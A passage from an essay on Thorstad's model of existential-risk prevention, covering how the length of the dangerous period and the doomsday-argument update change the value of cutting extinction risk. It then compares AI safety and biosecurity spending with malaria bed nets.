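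The result changes if the risk is high now but soon falls sharply. If it is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries, because anyone who survives the dangerous period can expect a very long future. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three centuries. If it lasts 50, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century, the same as in the simple model.

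Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. He finds little reason to expect humanity to become wise enough, and he thinks that settling space would protect people from asteroids better than from AI. A machine that controlled all life on Earth could probably also defeat a few colonists on Mars. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by helping a single authority to manage every other risk. In that case, the transition to advanced AI would still be dangerous, but its success would be unusually valuable.

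The birth-rank update would lower the probability of the long, safe future that makes prevention so valuable in Thorstad's model. In the case with two dangerous centuries, assuming 10 billion births a century, the update raises the chance of extinction this century from 20% to about 57% and lowers the chance of reaching the safe period from 64% to about 1.3%. The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth falls from 160 centuries to about three, even though the risk has nearly tripled. If the risk were 20% in every century, the cut would be worth about a tenth of a century with or without the update, because none of the likely futures is very long.

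These results concern the value of future centuries. Thorstad accepts that some work on extinction risk may be cheap enough to be justified by its benefits to people alive today, and his model does little to weaken that case.

### Priority among dangers and over other causes

Even if the doomsday argument affects whether a donor should fund work on extinction at all, it gives her no reason to move money between AI and pandemics, because the update multiplies the probability of extinction from each by about the same factor. The choice between them still depends on how much of each danger her money can remove.

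Updating on the doomsday argument can change how catastrophes rank in priority when one of them leaves survivors. The update raises the probability of extinction from AI far more than the probability that machines will rule humanity for thousands of years. Someone who had split her money equally between preventing the two, for the sake of people now alive, would therefore have a reason to move most of it to preventing extinction.

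The total level of risk matters more in the comparison with other causes. Thorstad illustrates this with a proposed $250 billion biosecurity programme that would reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% in every century. On the most favourable of three estimates of that risk, the programme costs less than a dollar per year of life added if the total risk to humanity is 1% a century. If the total is 20%, it costs $50 to $200, because other dangers may soon kill the people it saves. The best global health charities add a year of life for about $100. A high risk from AI can therefore make biosecurity less attractive than malaria prevention without changing biosecurity's rank among extinction risks.

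For AI itself, the result depends on whose lives count. Suppose the imaginary safety programme in the table costs $100 billion. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. Before the update, the programme saves 4 million present lives. Bed nets could save as many for $20 billion, so they would be the better way to help people now alive. After the update, the programme saves 41 million present lives, which would cost about $200 billion with bed nets, so the programme would be better. For a longtermist, the update raises the programme's cost from about four cents to about $9 for each future life it adds. She would still prefer it to bed nets, but by a much smaller margin, and she might prefer bed nets to a programme that was hundreds of times less effective.
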